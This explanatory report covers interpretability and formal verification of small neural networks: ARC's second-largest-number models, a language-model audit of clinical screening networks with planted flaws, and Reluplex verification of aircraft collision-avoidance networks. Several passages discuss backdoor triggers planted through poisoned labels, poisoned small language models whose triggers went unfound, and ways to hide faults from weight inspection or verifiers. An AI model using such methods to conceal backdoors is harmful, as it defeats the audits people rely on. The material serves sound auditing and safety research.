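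The models that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the list 4, 9, 7 the answer is "third". Each model is a recurrent network, which reads one number at a time and keeps a few activations, its hidden state, as its only memory. At every step it computes

new state = ReLU(W × old state + v × number just read),

where W and v contain weights. After the last number, a further set of weights turns the state into one logit for each position. With d hidden units and n numbers, the model has d² + d + nd parameters.

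The smallest model in this family has two units and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, in which one unit ends at ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other at ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the number read first. For 3 and 5, the state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0) and the logits are 2 and −2, so the model correctly answers "first".

The trained version comes close to this. Its logits are a piecewise linear function of the two numbers, with six pieces. In four of them, the weights clearly give the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients of the two numbers should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the model errs when the numbers are nearly the same. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Finding that rate by testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

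### What counts as understanding

ARC counts this calculation as an explanation because it deduces an estimate of the model's performance from its weights instead of inferring one from test runs. We can also calculate the average output of the XOR network from the beginning of this report without running the network. If its inputs are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, their sum follows a bell curve with variance 2, and standard formulas give an average activation of 0.5642 for h1 and 0.1996 for h2. The average output is therefore 0.5642 − 2 × 0.1996, or about 0.165.

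ARC has two standards for such estimates. The practical one is that, on average, an estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling (running the model on random inputs) with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and checking the method on every altered model.

Full understanding is a stricter standard, which ARC measures by counting surprises. A surprise is a fact about the weights that the explanation requires checking and that could have turned out otherwise. A yes-or-no fact with even odds adds one bit. The total for the ten-parameter model is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two pairs of nearly equal coefficients. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training needed to find the weights, and thinks 40 bits plausibly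 meets this condition. Checking every linear piece of a deep network would not meet it, because the number of pieces, and so of surprises, grows exponentially with depth.

The 32-parameter model has four units, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries among the model's weights to shorten the calculation, and roughly matched the performance of sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding.

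### The model with 432 parameters

The next model that ARC has studied closely has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. At 432 parameters it is one short of the clinical network in the next section. ARC has a good account of five of its units. Two of them, which ARC numbers 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes on the sum of the two old activations, and unit 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the numbers 2, 5, 3 and 6:

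| number read | unit 2 | unit 4 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Unit 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the largest. Units 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but unit 6 leaves the second-to-last number out of the comparison and unit 1 leaves out the third-to-last. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 units.

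The trained model has only 16 units, so it must do something else as well, and most of its other 11 units are densely connected. All the descriptions above are approximations, and ARC can't explain how their errors build up, so it can't use what it knows to produce a competitive estimate of the 95.3 per cent. ARC says matching sampling here would be a major research breakthrough.

Sampling is hard to beat on a model this small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs in well under a second, which typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy.

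### Whether the standard asks too much

One objection is that sampling gives the accuracy with so little compute that failing to beat it may be weak evidence about whether anyone understands the model. Nanda and colleagues didn't derive their network's accuracy from its weights either, but by changing the network and running it, they found out what it computes and when it learned to do so.

An explanation that fails ARC's standard can also help a tester. In the 432-parameter model, the maximum that units 2 and 4 track never falls below zero. If fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, the second-largest is negative, and the leave-one-out maxima can't be used to identify it. About 1 per cent of random lists are like this. The other 11 units may handle these lists correctly, but a tester who knows about the problem would try them first.

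ARC replies that estimating accuracy is only practice for estimating the probability of rarer events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, whereas someone who knows how the detector works can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

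But the sampling target is a poor measure for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is very accurate in absolute terms. For an event with a probability of one in a million, that guess has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while 1,000 random runs have an expected squared error of about 10⁻⁹, so the guess is more accurate than sampling without any understanding of the model. Sampling becomes more accurate once the budget exceeds about a million runs, and ARC wants its methods to match sampling at every budget, but for rare events the error relative to the true probability is a better test.

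The standard may also be too weak, at least for explanations meant for people. ARC says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, as long as an algorithm can use it, and doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for this. A doctor or an engineer can get an excellent estimate from such an explanation and still have nothing to check against what they know.

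Still, the standard makes it hard to claim too much, which matters because the usual alternative is an analyst's judgement. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. Their more modest goal is to determine whether two networks use the same method, without identifying it. They wrote six programs for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. By comparing activations across many such variants, they could tell which networks came from the same program. A tester could use this to check whether an explanation of one network also applies to another, but would have to get the explanation some other way.

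ARC's target seems a reasonable test of whether an explanation is complete, but too strict a test of whether it is useful. The five units show the difference, since a researcher can use them to decide what to test but not to predict how often the model will fail.

### Attempts since the release

Several readers worked on the 432-parameter model. One fitted the activations of four units with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fits the activations well but does not derive them from the weights.

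Keane found that the model was always right when he set all inputs except the two largest to zero, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. Switching off almost any unit seriously harmed the model's performance, which means that it has little redundancy. Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the model reads, and that the output weights convert its angle into a position in the list.

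Keane records which ReLUs are active at each step. While that pattern stays the same, each active ReLU passes its value on and the rest output zero, so the calculation is linear and he can combine the steps into one. This makes the model much easier to analyse, but ARC's standard requires deducing the patterns and how often they occur from the weights. Keane was not sure that his work met the requirements.

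ARC has since had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of ordinary layered networks with random weights. The method resembles the XOR network calculation above, but it carries an approximate distribution of activations through each layer in turn and corrects for departures from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling over a wide range of compute limits, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because ARC had not optimised the program. It also sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true value for probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar effort.

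Random weights help because they keep the departures from a bell curve small and predictable. Training can make particular departures important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC describes the result as part of the base case of a proof by induction, in which training is the much harder inductive step.

Hilton presented the small models again in a talk on 31 August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026). In the abstract, he describes matching sampling as a practical target on the way to complete understanding, and says that even this can be surprisingly difficult. He does not announce a solution for the 432-parameter model in the abstract.

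## A 433-parameter clinical network audited from its weights

The clinical network has 433 parameters, one more than ARC's unexplained model, but an auditor can ask an easier question about it. Four written rules determine the right answer for every input, so the auditor only has to find out whether the network obeys them. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave this task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It received the rules and the weights as text, with no data, tools or way to run code. The term "weight-space programming" comes from MIT researchers, who had used another language model, GPT-6 Astra, to read and write the raw weights of small networks.

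### The screening task

Before a hospital uses a new model in radiotherapy, it commissions the model by running it on cases with known answers. If those cases resemble the training data too closely, a model that has learned a shortcut will pass. Nusrat and Nusrat wanted to know whether reading the weights would reveal the shortcut.

Their networks screen requests for head-and-neck treatment plans. A request sets a radiation dose, in gray (Gy), for the region around the tumour, called the target, and dose limits for nearby organs. Some requests are physically impossible, and the network should escalate these to a physicist. It should send all others to automated planning. The protocol requires escalation if at least one of four rules applies:

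| rule | escalate if |
|---|---|
| A | the dose that 95 per cent of the target must reach is above the cap on its hottest spot |
| B | more than 0.1 cc of the mandible (lower jaw) must receive that dose, and the dose is above the mandible's limit |
| C | the spinal cord's limit is below the lowest maximum dose achievable for this patient (the cord floor) |
| D | a goal names a structure that is missing from the patient's data |

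For Rule B, suppose a 200 cc target contains 18 cc of mandible. At most 5 per cent of the target, or 10 cc, may receive less than the required dose. Even if all 10 cc is mandible, the other 8 cc of mandible must receive the required dose, so the request is impossible if the mandible's limit is below that dose.

The network has eight inputs: the required dose, the cap, the mandible's limit, the volume of mandible inside the target, the target's volume, the cord limit, the cord floor and a flag for a missing structure. They feed 16 ReLU units, which feed another 16, which feed a single score. A score above zero means escalate. The parameters add up as follows:

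- first layer: 8 × 16 weights + 16 biases = 144
- second layer: 16 × 16 weights + 16 biases = 272
- output: 16 weights + 1 bias = 17

The network has 433 parameters in total. Nusrat and Nusrat studied the effect of size using networks with 32 or 64 units per layer, which have 1,377 and 4,801 parameters when counted the same way.

### The planted flaws

The main test used 21 networks, three for each of seven conditions. In four of the conditions, one rule applied in training only when another did: B only with A, A only with C, C only with D, and D only with A. In the first of these, a network could escalate every request that met rule B by checking rule A alone, so training did not require it to learn rule B. The asthma and inhaler inputs in the pneumonia example raise the same problem.

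In the fifth condition, the training labels followed an outdated cord rule that escalated a request only if the cord limit was more than 3 Gy below the floor. In the sixth, the labels contained a hidden trigger that sent requests with a missing structure to planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cc. The seventh had no planted flaw.

Nusrat and Nusrat confirmed each flaw by testing the networks before any audit. The networks got at least 98 per cent of the affected requests wrong when the cap, mandible or cord rule was hidden or the cord threshold was shifted. They got 54 to 68 per cent wrong when the missing-structure rule was hidden, and the trigger networks got 58 to 96 per cent wrong. Such a flaw can be easy to miss. The four networks in an earlier pilot caught none of the requests that broke only rule B, but they handled every other type in one test set perfectly.

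### Reading a threshold from one unit

The shifted cord rule can be read from a single unit. Doses enter the network after a change of scale, in which 50 is subtracted and the result divided by 10, so 46 Gy becomes −0.4. Take a first-layer unit with weight w on the cord floor, weight −w on the cord limit, bias b and negligible weights on everything else. Its sum is

w × (floor − 50)/10 − w × (limit − 50)/10 + b = w × (floor − limit)/10 + b

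For positive w, this is above zero when the floor exceeds the limit by more than −10b/w Gy, the unit's switch-on point. With w = 1.0 and b = −0.26, the switch-on point is 2.6 Gy. A request with a cord limit of 44 Gy and a floor of 46 Gy breaks rule C by 2 Gy, but the unit's sum is 0.2 − 0.26 = −0.06, so its activation is zero. Unless another unit responds, the network treats the request as if it satisfied rule C.

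Those two weights are an illustration, but the real networks are similar. In the three networks with the shifted rule, the lowest switch-on point of any cord unit was between 2.5 and 2.7 Gy. In the other networks with such a unit, it was never above 0.03 Gy. The decision changes nearer 3 Gy, presumably because the activation must grow a little before it pushes the score above zero.

Claude made the same calculation in its answers and described a shift of about 3 Gy in all three networks. Its repairs changed only the biases of one to three units. In the example, setting b to zero would also move the switch-on point to zero.

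The switch-on point is a better guide than the size of a weight, because rescaling a unit multiplies b and w by the same factor and doesn't change their ratio. But the switch-on point describes the network's behaviour only if one unit produces most of the effect. If several units with different switch-on points contribute to the same threshold, their combined effect also depends on the later layers.

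### What the blind audit found

Claude had to state whether each network followed the protocol for every request in the permitted ranges, describe any deviation as a condition on the inputs, and return the smallest set of weight changes that would correct it. The instructions for each network differed only in the weights. Nusrat and Nusrat then tested every claim and repair on about 420,000 synthetic requests. They counted a flaw as detected only if the claimed deviation was real and covered at least half of the network's failures in the planted region.

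| planted flaw | detected | parameters changed in each network | correct decisions made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule A (cap) hidden | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 | none |
| rule B (mandible) hidden | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 | none |
| rule C (cord) hidden | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 | none |
| rule D (missing structure) hidden | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| cord threshold shifted by 3 Gy | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 in one network, 18 in another |
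| hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1,181 in one network |
| none | 2 of 3 cleared, one by a forced verdict | 0, 0, 2 | 2,018 in one network |

Claude correctly diagnosed 16 of the 18 flawed networks (95 per cent confidence interval 67 to 97 per cent), and its edits removed all 16 flaws. The median repair changed three parameters.

Claude could not have made these diagnoses from the protocol alone. When it had to guess without seeing any weights, it ranked rule B as the most likely failure in all three attempts and expected too many escalations, whereas the planted flaw causes too few. With the weights, it named the right rule in all nine networks where the hidden rule was A, C or D. Of 49 claims about deviations across all the audits, four were false, and all four named rule B in a network where rule B worked. Three of them came from weight reading, in answers marked as unfinished. When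 Claude did not finish the analysis, it seems to have fallen back on rule B, the most conspicuous rule and the one it had guessed without the weights.

The hidden triggers were much harder to find. Claude found the one in the second network, reported that the third network followed the protocol, and claimed a rule-B flaw in the first that didn't exist. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got a similar result with small language models: GPT-6 Astra often picked out the poisoned one of a pair but never found its trigger. Cryptographers have shown how to build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal, so passing an audit of the weights can't rule them out.

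Other language models read four of the same networks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found all three flaws, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 wrongly reported a flaw in the healthy network. The older Opus 4.6 reached no verdict on any of the four, but its replies were limited to half the length, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models' relative ability.

### Why a healthy network is harder to clear

A hospital that wants to use a model needs an auditor who can say that nothing is wrong with it, and Claude was unreliable at this. It read five healthy networks, including two from the pilot, and cleared only two without a forced verdict (an answer Nusrat and Nusrat demanded after the time or length limit ran out). Those two clearances took 16 and 38 minutes. Claude cleared a third network in a forced verdict, but described that answer as tentative and unchecked. Its forced verdict on the fourth reported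 a flaw that wasn't there, and it never reached a verdict on the fifth.

A single unit can show that a network is broken, as the cord threshold does. To clear a network, the auditor has to rule out errors everywhere, including those that arise only from combinations of units. Each of the 32 hidden units can be on or off, so there are up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) patterns. Most of them can't occur, but the network applies a different linear formula in each one that can. A unit that looks wrong may also be harmless because another unit corrects it, as h2 corrects h1 in the XOR network.

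Other evidence suggests that language models are better at the local part of this work. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image networks with about 125,000 parameters. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the calculation between them. Such a reading could find a displaced threshold and still be useless for a clearance. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested the related skill of recognising when a requested edit to a network can't work and should not be attempted. The three Claude models in their test scored about as well as random guessing.

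The way the audits were run may have made healthy networks look harder to clear than they are. An automatic safety filter in the interface interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, compared with one of 23 audits of networks with hidden rules or shifted thresholds. One of the two clearances also needed about 275,000 tokens (word fragments) of output, more than any first-round audit could use. But it is unclear whether more reasoning would help, because seven early audits at the highest effort setting produced about 480,000 tokens each without reaching a verdict.

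There is also a problem with the question, because Claude had to say whether a network was right for every request, and four of the five "healthy" networks made between one and seven errors on the 416,809 test requests. A strictly correct auditor would have rejected those four. A hospital might accept a handful of errors in 400,000 requests, but that decision depends on how often the network fails and how badly, and a yes-or-no reading of the weights doesn't show either.

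### Cheaper ways to find the same flaws

Most of what Claude found could be found without a language model. If a network ignores a rule, training should do little to strengthen the weights on that rule's inputs. For each input, Nusrat and Nusrat took the square root of the sum of the squares of its 16 outgoing first-layer weights. They then flagged the rule whose own inputs had the smallest average. This identified the hidden rule in all 12 networks of the main test that had one, and in eight more from the pilot and the size comparison. It found none of the three shifted thresholds, but checking the lowest cord switch-on point found them all. Neither statistic found a trigger.

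The comparison unfairly favors the two statistics, because Nusrat and Nusrat chose them knowing which flaws they had planted, while Claude had to work out what to look for. The first statistic also always picks out some rule, even in a healthy network, and rescaling the units could change which one without changing any decisions. Still, the success of such simple checks shows that the hidden rules and shifted thresholds were easy to see in the weights.

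Black-box testing was faster than reading the weights. Claude received the protocol but not the weights, and could try up to three batches of 50 requests and see the scores. In 1.8 to 3.0 minutes per network, it found all four kinds of hidden rule and the shifted threshold, each tested in one network, and correctly judged one healthy network to be healthy. It also found one of three triggers, but not the one it had found from the weights.

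The best detector was a simple test against the written protocol. Nusrat and Nusrat turned the four rules into code and compared the code's answers with the networks' on 399,528 requests. Running all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds.

| networks | errors per network |
|---|---|
| hidden rule or shifted threshold | 10,523 to 76,876 |
| hidden trigger | 354 to 473 |
| healthy | 0 to 3 |

Every flawed network, including the three with triggers, is clearly distinguishable from every healthy one. The number of requests matters because, when requests are drawn uniformly, only about one in 400 has both a missing structure and a target volume in the trigger's range. A random sample of 150 would contain no such requests about two times in three, while a sample of 400,000 would contain about 1,000.

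Drawing the test requests from the full range of inputs also mattered, because a test set with the same gaps as the training data would have missed the hidden rules however large it was. Formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a range, would probably do better still on networks this small, as Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge, but they didn't try it.

A hospital that can write its protocol as code can screen requests with that code and does not need the network. Nusrat and Nusrat treat the network as a stand-in for models whose intended behaviour nobody can write down so exactly. A language model might be useful in such cases because it can start from a protocol in ordinary prose. But the protocol in this study was exact, so the experiment does not show how well Claude would handle a vague one.

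A follow-up, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), suggests that the ban on tools mattered more than access to the weights. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra could read only clinical networks with on the order of a thousand weights or fewer, and its results varied between repeats. With a calculator, it read and audited networks accurately at every size tested, up to 38,401 weights, and did just as well when it saw only their predictions. The follow-up also concludes that declaring a network healthy is harder than finding a planted fault, and that simple programs are often as good and faster.

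Reading the weights can add an explanation of how a flaw works. In its answers, Claude said which units carried each rule and which the network did not use. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a benefit, but they did not score these explanations or test them by switching off the named units.

### Repairs that failed in 16-bit arithmetic

The main advantage of the repairs is their small size. A physicist can read a change to three parameters and know that the rest of the network is unchanged. Conventional fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight to fit correctly labelled examples, also repaired all 18 flawed networks. With the networks' own training schedule, it took about three seconds, repaired the triggers too, and typically turned only three correct decisions into wrong ones. But it changed 432 or 433 of the 433 parameters.

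A small edit can still be unsafe. One of Claude's mistaken edits changed a single parameter and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong, and every new error was a missed escalation. Another changed two parameters and made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. A unit's bias affects every request for which the unit is active, so the number of parameters changed is a poor guide to the number of decisions affected. Nusrat and Nusrat say that a repaired network would need commissioning again in any case.

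To restore hidden rules A, B and C, Claude wrote new detectors into existing units. In the pilot, rule B needed two first-layer units, one for each of its conditions, and a second-layer unit that became active only when both conditions held. Nearly all of these units had been active on fewer than 3 per cent of requests, so Claude could reuse them without changing much else. Some edits used weights of up to 20 million to make the new detectors respond sharply, and these worked in the main tests.

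Many systems run networks in 16-bit arithmetic because it is faster. The standard 16-bit format can't hold a number above 65,504, and anything much larger becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying infinity by zero, gives the special value "not a number". The network escalates a request if its score is above zero. "Not a number" doesn't count as above zero, so a request with that score isn't escalated.

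When Nusrat and Nusrat ran the repaired networks in 16-bit arithmetic, all eight edits with weights of 100,000 or more failed. In seven of them, the score was undefined for every request, and every request went to automated planning, including those that a physicist should have seen. Accuracy fell to 24.8 per cent, the share of requests that belong in planning. The eighth network, repaired by Sonnet 5.5, failed on about half of the requests. Another repair used weights of 50,000, which fit into the format, but its accuracy fell to 78.5 per cent, possibly because a weight of 50,000 times an activation of 2 is already too large.

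A tester who read these weights, or ran the network in higher precision, would have approved it, because the formula was right even though the deployed program no longer computed it. The equivalence between rescaled networks can fail in the same way. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a million and dividing its outgoing weights by a million gives a mathematically equivalent network, but its outputs may differ from the original's in 16 bits. A tester therefore has to inspect and run the model with the number format, rounding and software it will have in use. Nusrat and Nusrat took the useful precaution of rounding all weights to four decimal places and using the rounded values both in Claude's instructions and in every test. Ahmed rebuilt each image network from the printed weights and found that rounding changed accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

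### A quick study of small networks

The study is a preprint dated 3 November 2026. All the audits ran on 2 November, the day the MIT researchers published their method. Nusrat and Nusrat revised the procedure as they went. They introduced the 45-minute limit after the seven audits at the highest setting failed, and added forced verdicts after the pilot. A fault in their monitoring script ended four audits early, and they repeated three of them with more room for reasoning than in the first round. Neither counting the faulty originals as failures nor excluding the forced verdicts changes the number of flaws detected. The scoring rules for the main test were in place before anyone read its answers.

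The narrow range of flaws is a more serious limit. The three networks in each condition differ only in their random starting point, so the confidence interval applies to more networks of the same kind but not to other flaws. All the hidden rules and shifted thresholds were visible in single units. Each network in the main test also had only one planted flaw, so Claude had to find only that one. The pilot networks had a second, accidental flaw. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, they sent it to automated planning in about a quarter of cases. Claude did not report this flaw in any of the four pilot networks.

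Claude repaired all four larger networks, and did so faster than the small ones, but this does not show that the method scales, because all four had the same hidden rule and the simple weight statistic found it too. Printing the weights also soon becomes impractical. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, measured about 4.6 tokens per weight at three decimal places, so a network with a million parameters would need about 4.6 million tokens before any reasoning began. The networks that outline organs on medical scans have millions of parameters and take images as input, whereas the 433-parameter network takes eight named quantities. For models of that size, Nusrat and Nusrat expect that the auditor would need a workspace for calculation and a budget of test requests.

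## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and proof by exhaustive analysis

Nusrat and Nusrat compared their clinical networks with the protocol on about 400,000 requests. But doses can take any value in a range, so a fault could lie between the requests they tested. In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes a network and a precisely stated property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the range or returns a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a family of networks that tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, and researchers still use these networks to test new verifiers.

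### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The networks were an early prototype for ACAS Xu. Its developers had been using a table that gives the right manoeuvre for each combination of sensor readings. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified flight hardware, whereas the 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It uses a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine.

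Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, some 30 times as many as the clinical network. Earlier systems were certified partly on the basis of 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that simulation can't show a network is free of faults, because the network's inputs vary continuously.

### Splitting a network into cases

The basic method works on the nine-parameter XOR network too. Suppose both inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and we want to know which outputs are possible.

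The sum s = x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The second unit receives s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The output is h1 − 2·h2, so it must lie between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. These simple bounds are correct but too wide, because the lower one combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 1, and no input produces both.

Splitting on whether h2 is active gives the exact answer:

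- If h2 is inactive, s is at most 1 and the output is s, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If h2 is active, s is at least 1 and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The output is therefore always between 0 and 1. Within each case, the network is a single linear formula, whose highest and lowest values are easy to compute. The first unit needs no split because its sum is never negative. Testing a million random inputs would have suggested the same range without proving it. The proof depends on the range of inputs. If they could go up to 2, the output could be negative, and a verifier checking for this might return (2, 2), where the output is −2.

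Each unit may double the number of cases, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting units into cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints, by giving each unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. Reluplex lets these values temporarily violate the ReLU function, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs.

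The solver also narrows the range of each variable as it runs. Once a unit's range no longer crosses zero, the unit is settled and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units settled all the rest. Thirty nested splits produce at most about a billion cases, and many end early in a contradiction.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks it applied to. Some apply to only one network because they describe one situation.

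| property | networks | result | hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 8 |
| 4. intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3 |
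| 5. intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 |
| 9. intruder near, last advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. intruder far away, another network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 6 |

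The finished runs took about ten days of computing in total. Completing them was a large advance, since earlier verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight much simpler questions about two of the networks, the best of the general-purpose solvers answered only three, with four hours allowed for each question. Reluplex answered all eight in under two minutes each.

The counterexample to property 8 is an input on which the network disagrees with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, which was the clearest fault in the study, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But such testing could not have produced the study's 130 proofs, each of which covers every input in its range.

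The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of that range. Katz and colleagues also took five inputs to one network and tested whether small changes to each could change the advisory. For one of these inputs, they proved in 6 seconds that no change of up to 0.01 in any of the five (rescaled) quantities would do so. Allowing changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. They wanted to prove something similar for all inputs at once, by comparing two copies of a network on neighbouring inputs, but managed it only for small networks.

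Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It monitored the rounding error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but its designers say this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer. Results marked "proved" in the table therefore carry a small risk of numerical error.

### Why no verifier can always be fast

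Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. Such a puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a list of clauses like "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. One ReLU unit can check a clause. If q1, q2 and q3 are 1 when the three parts of the clause hold and 0 when they don't, then

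y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

is 1 if at least one part holds and 0 otherwise. With a true, b false and c true, the sum is 1 and y = 1. With a false instead, the sum is 0 and y = 0. Adding up the y values of all n clauses gives a network that can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can.

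The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, every verifier will take impractically long on some networks. It doesn't identify those networks or establish that they include the ones people actually train. Verification time can differ enormously between networks of the same size. Reluplex needed five hours for property 5 and never finished property 7, which allowed the intruder to be in any direction and on any heading. When a verifier runs out of time, its user still doesn't know whether the property holds. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, however long the search took.

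How hard it is to prove a property of a network can depend on the stored weights as well as the function they compute. The tool Relusplitter replaces units that are always on or always off with units that can be either, producing an equivalent network on which the same property is harder to prove. A developer could use this to make a network without faults hard to check. A developer could also hide a fault, if the cryptographic assumptions behind undetectable triggers hold.

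### How later verifiers avoid most of the cases

Tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. The simple bounds on the XOR network were too wide because they treated h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on s. A verifier can tighten them by bounding h2 above and below with straight lines in s.

For s between 0 and 2, h2 = ReLU(s − 1) is at most s/2, the line joining its end points, so the output, s − 2·h2, is at least s − s = 0. Any line a(s − 1) with a between 0 and 1 stays at or below h2, and setting a = ½ shows that the output is at most s − (s − 1) = 1. Together, the two lines give the exact range, 0 to 1, without splitting into cases. A poorly chosen slope gives a looser range, since a = 0 and a = 1 both give an upper bound of 2.

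In larger networks the lines leave a gap between the computed bounds and the true range of outputs, so the verifier has to split some units into cases and compute new bounds for each case. Once the bounds prove the property for a case, the verifier discards it without splitting it further. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines automatically and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

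α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions by finding a proof or a counterexample. A deliberately simple entry, which looks for counterexamples and then tries bounds without splitting the problem into cases, settled 1,551, so nearly half of the questions needed no case analysis.

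The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. The competition checks each of the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one, for a total of 186 checks. Three tools settled all of them, including the five that Reluplex could not settle, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in 47. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, because the three tools ran on graphics processors.

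| networks | parameters | inputs that can vary | questions | settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| wear predictors for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 |
| small image classifiers, short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 |
| larger image classifiers (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
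| road-scene generators, each joined to a network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |

The table shows that parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The image generators are by far the table's largest networks, but only five input numbers can vary, and only within small ranges. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, and even tiny changes to all of them can leave many units undecided. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the questions about it cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Transformers are harder for verifiers because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation. The competition's image transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

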